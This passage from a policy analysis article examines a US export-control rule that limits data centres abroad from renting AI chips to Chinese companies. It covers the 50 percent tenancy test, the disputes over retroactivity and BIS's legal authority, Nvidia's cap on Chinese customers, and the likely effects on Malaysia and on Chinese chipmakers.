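| 700 | 700 to one company | No | Yes | Yes |
| 700 | 350 each to two unrelated companies | No | No | Apparently not |
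| 2,000 | 700 to one company | No | No | No |
| 2,000 | 900 to one company | Yes | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 200 each to four companies | Yes | No | Yes |

An operator therefore can't avoid the rules by building a chain of small data centres, each for a single Chinese tenant. It might avoid them by putting two Chinese tenants in each, because BIS's example refers to one company with more than half of a data centre. But these are only examples, and BIS could decide that a data centre serving only Chinese companies is "for" them too.

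The reinterpretation only adds another test for future shipments, but it could mean that operators committed violations for three years in a business they thought was legal. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres "contestable".

BIS has a reasonable textual argument. The control applies to chips "for" a Chinese company, which is broader than chips sent "to" one. If a Malaysian operator orders 5,000 H100s because a Chinese developer has agreed to rent all of them, the order can naturally be described as "for" the developer. This reading is also consistent with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which hold that the rental is not an export, since the earlier shipment of the chips to Malaysia was one. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*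 described worldwide licence requirements for certain uses "conducted on behalf of" companies headquartered in China, though it didn't say that these included renting.

BIS's own conduct points the other way:

- In October 2023, in the rule that created the control, it wrote that it was still considering what to do about renting.
- In May 2025 it treated training for Chinese companies on rented chips as a red flag for weapons and intelligence uses. It would have had less need for that warning if a majority rental already required a licence.
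- In May 2026 its guidance on the control began by describing exports "to" companies with Chinese headquarters, and allowed genuine data-centre operators to continue.
- It supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access.

The phrase "for an entity" also doesn't specify a percentage. A lawyer in 2024 might have advised a client that buying chips for a single Chinese tenant was risky, but couldn't have known that the threshold would be 50 percent. Wiley states that before the November rule, US controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to users in restricted countries.

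BIS's reading is therefore fairly convincing for a cluster that an operator bought for one Chinese customer, but weak for a general-purpose data centre where a Chinese customer's share happened to grow to 51 percent. A company running the second kind of data centre would have to admit to a violation it may not think it committed if it disclosed, but would lose the credit for coming forward if it stayed silent and BIS later investigated. At a hearing over a civil penalty, a company could argue that it had relied on BIS's published opinions.

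### Does BIS have the power?

The other objection is that the Export Control Reform Act may not let BIS regulate services at all. WilmerHale argues that the rule seems to cover both the export of the chips and the service a foreign company provides with them. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a new law to regulate such services, but it then acted without one.

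BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls, according to Greenberg Traurig. Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips, and BIS wants to keep them from using the same computing power remotely to train advanced models. BIS says such models could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, help attackers disable critical infrastructure, and upset military balances.

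These dangers explain why BIS wants the power, but its legal case for having it rests on how it wrote the rule. Section 744.24 requires a licence to send a chip to a data centre that rents out computing power, but doesn't directly forbid the renting. BIS has long made exports depend on their end use, and its 2022 supercomputer control worked the same way. Its legal case therefore seems fairly strong for new shipments.

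BIS's position is weaker for chips that were already abroad, because it has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the chip even if the chip doesn't move and its owner doesn't change. Its case for requiring a licence to continue an existing service is weaker still, because even the use stays the same. An operator's lawyers would certainly cite support for the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power. That support doesn't prove it, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it thinks it already has.

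### Nvidia, Malaysia and the Chinese market

Nvidia had begun restricting rentals before BIS did. In early November the *Financial Times* reported that the company had told cloud providers to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of their business. According to TechRadar, Nvidia introduced the condition during the summer for future contracts worldwide, and its sales staff passed it on verbally. Tom's Hardware also found no sign of an official written policy (*Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*).

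Nvidia's cap resembles BIS's 50 percent test, but TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue, while BIS counts computing power. If Chinese customers pay more per chip, a provider could exceed Nvidia's cap and still pass BIS's test. The cap also covers all Chinese customers together, so it would stop the two-tenant arrangement that seems to pass both of BIS's tests. But a provider with 100,000 chips could stay under Nvidia's cap while renting tens of thousands to Chinese companies, which is far above the 12 million limit.

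In its public statement on the cap, Nvidia said that US policy encouraged cloud companies "to win business everywhere they can". But it was already warning chip buyers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them and Nvidia to legal risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Nvidia also required partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status. A Singaporean cloud provider told reporters that it had become hard to find enough international customers outside America.

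Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, according to CIMB, a Malaysian bank. The bank's worst case combines the rule's effects on renting with those of the new licence for chip imports. In that case, a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the effect and said "We will comply", according to *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* in The Straits Times. He noted that Western companies run most of the country's largest data centres and mainly use the capacity themselves.

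Compliance will be difficult because the Malaysian government doesn't yet know which data centres have Chinese customers. It is collecting the information and asking Washington for clarification. A bill on data centres is due to reach parliament in 2027, so operators will probably have to decide whether to apply for American licences before the disclosure law is in force.

Analysts disagree more about the later effects on China than about the immediate one. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University interviewed by Pak, expects higher costs and slower innovation for Chinese AI firms, but "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, which gain customers who can no longer rent Nvidia's chips. Those chipmakers already can't meet demand. Triolo thinks that could begin to change in 2027, after four years of work on replacements for the equipment the United States has cut off.

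The rule may also change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked data centres. President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen in the week the rule took effect, and export controls were expected to come up. A year earlier, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after the two met.
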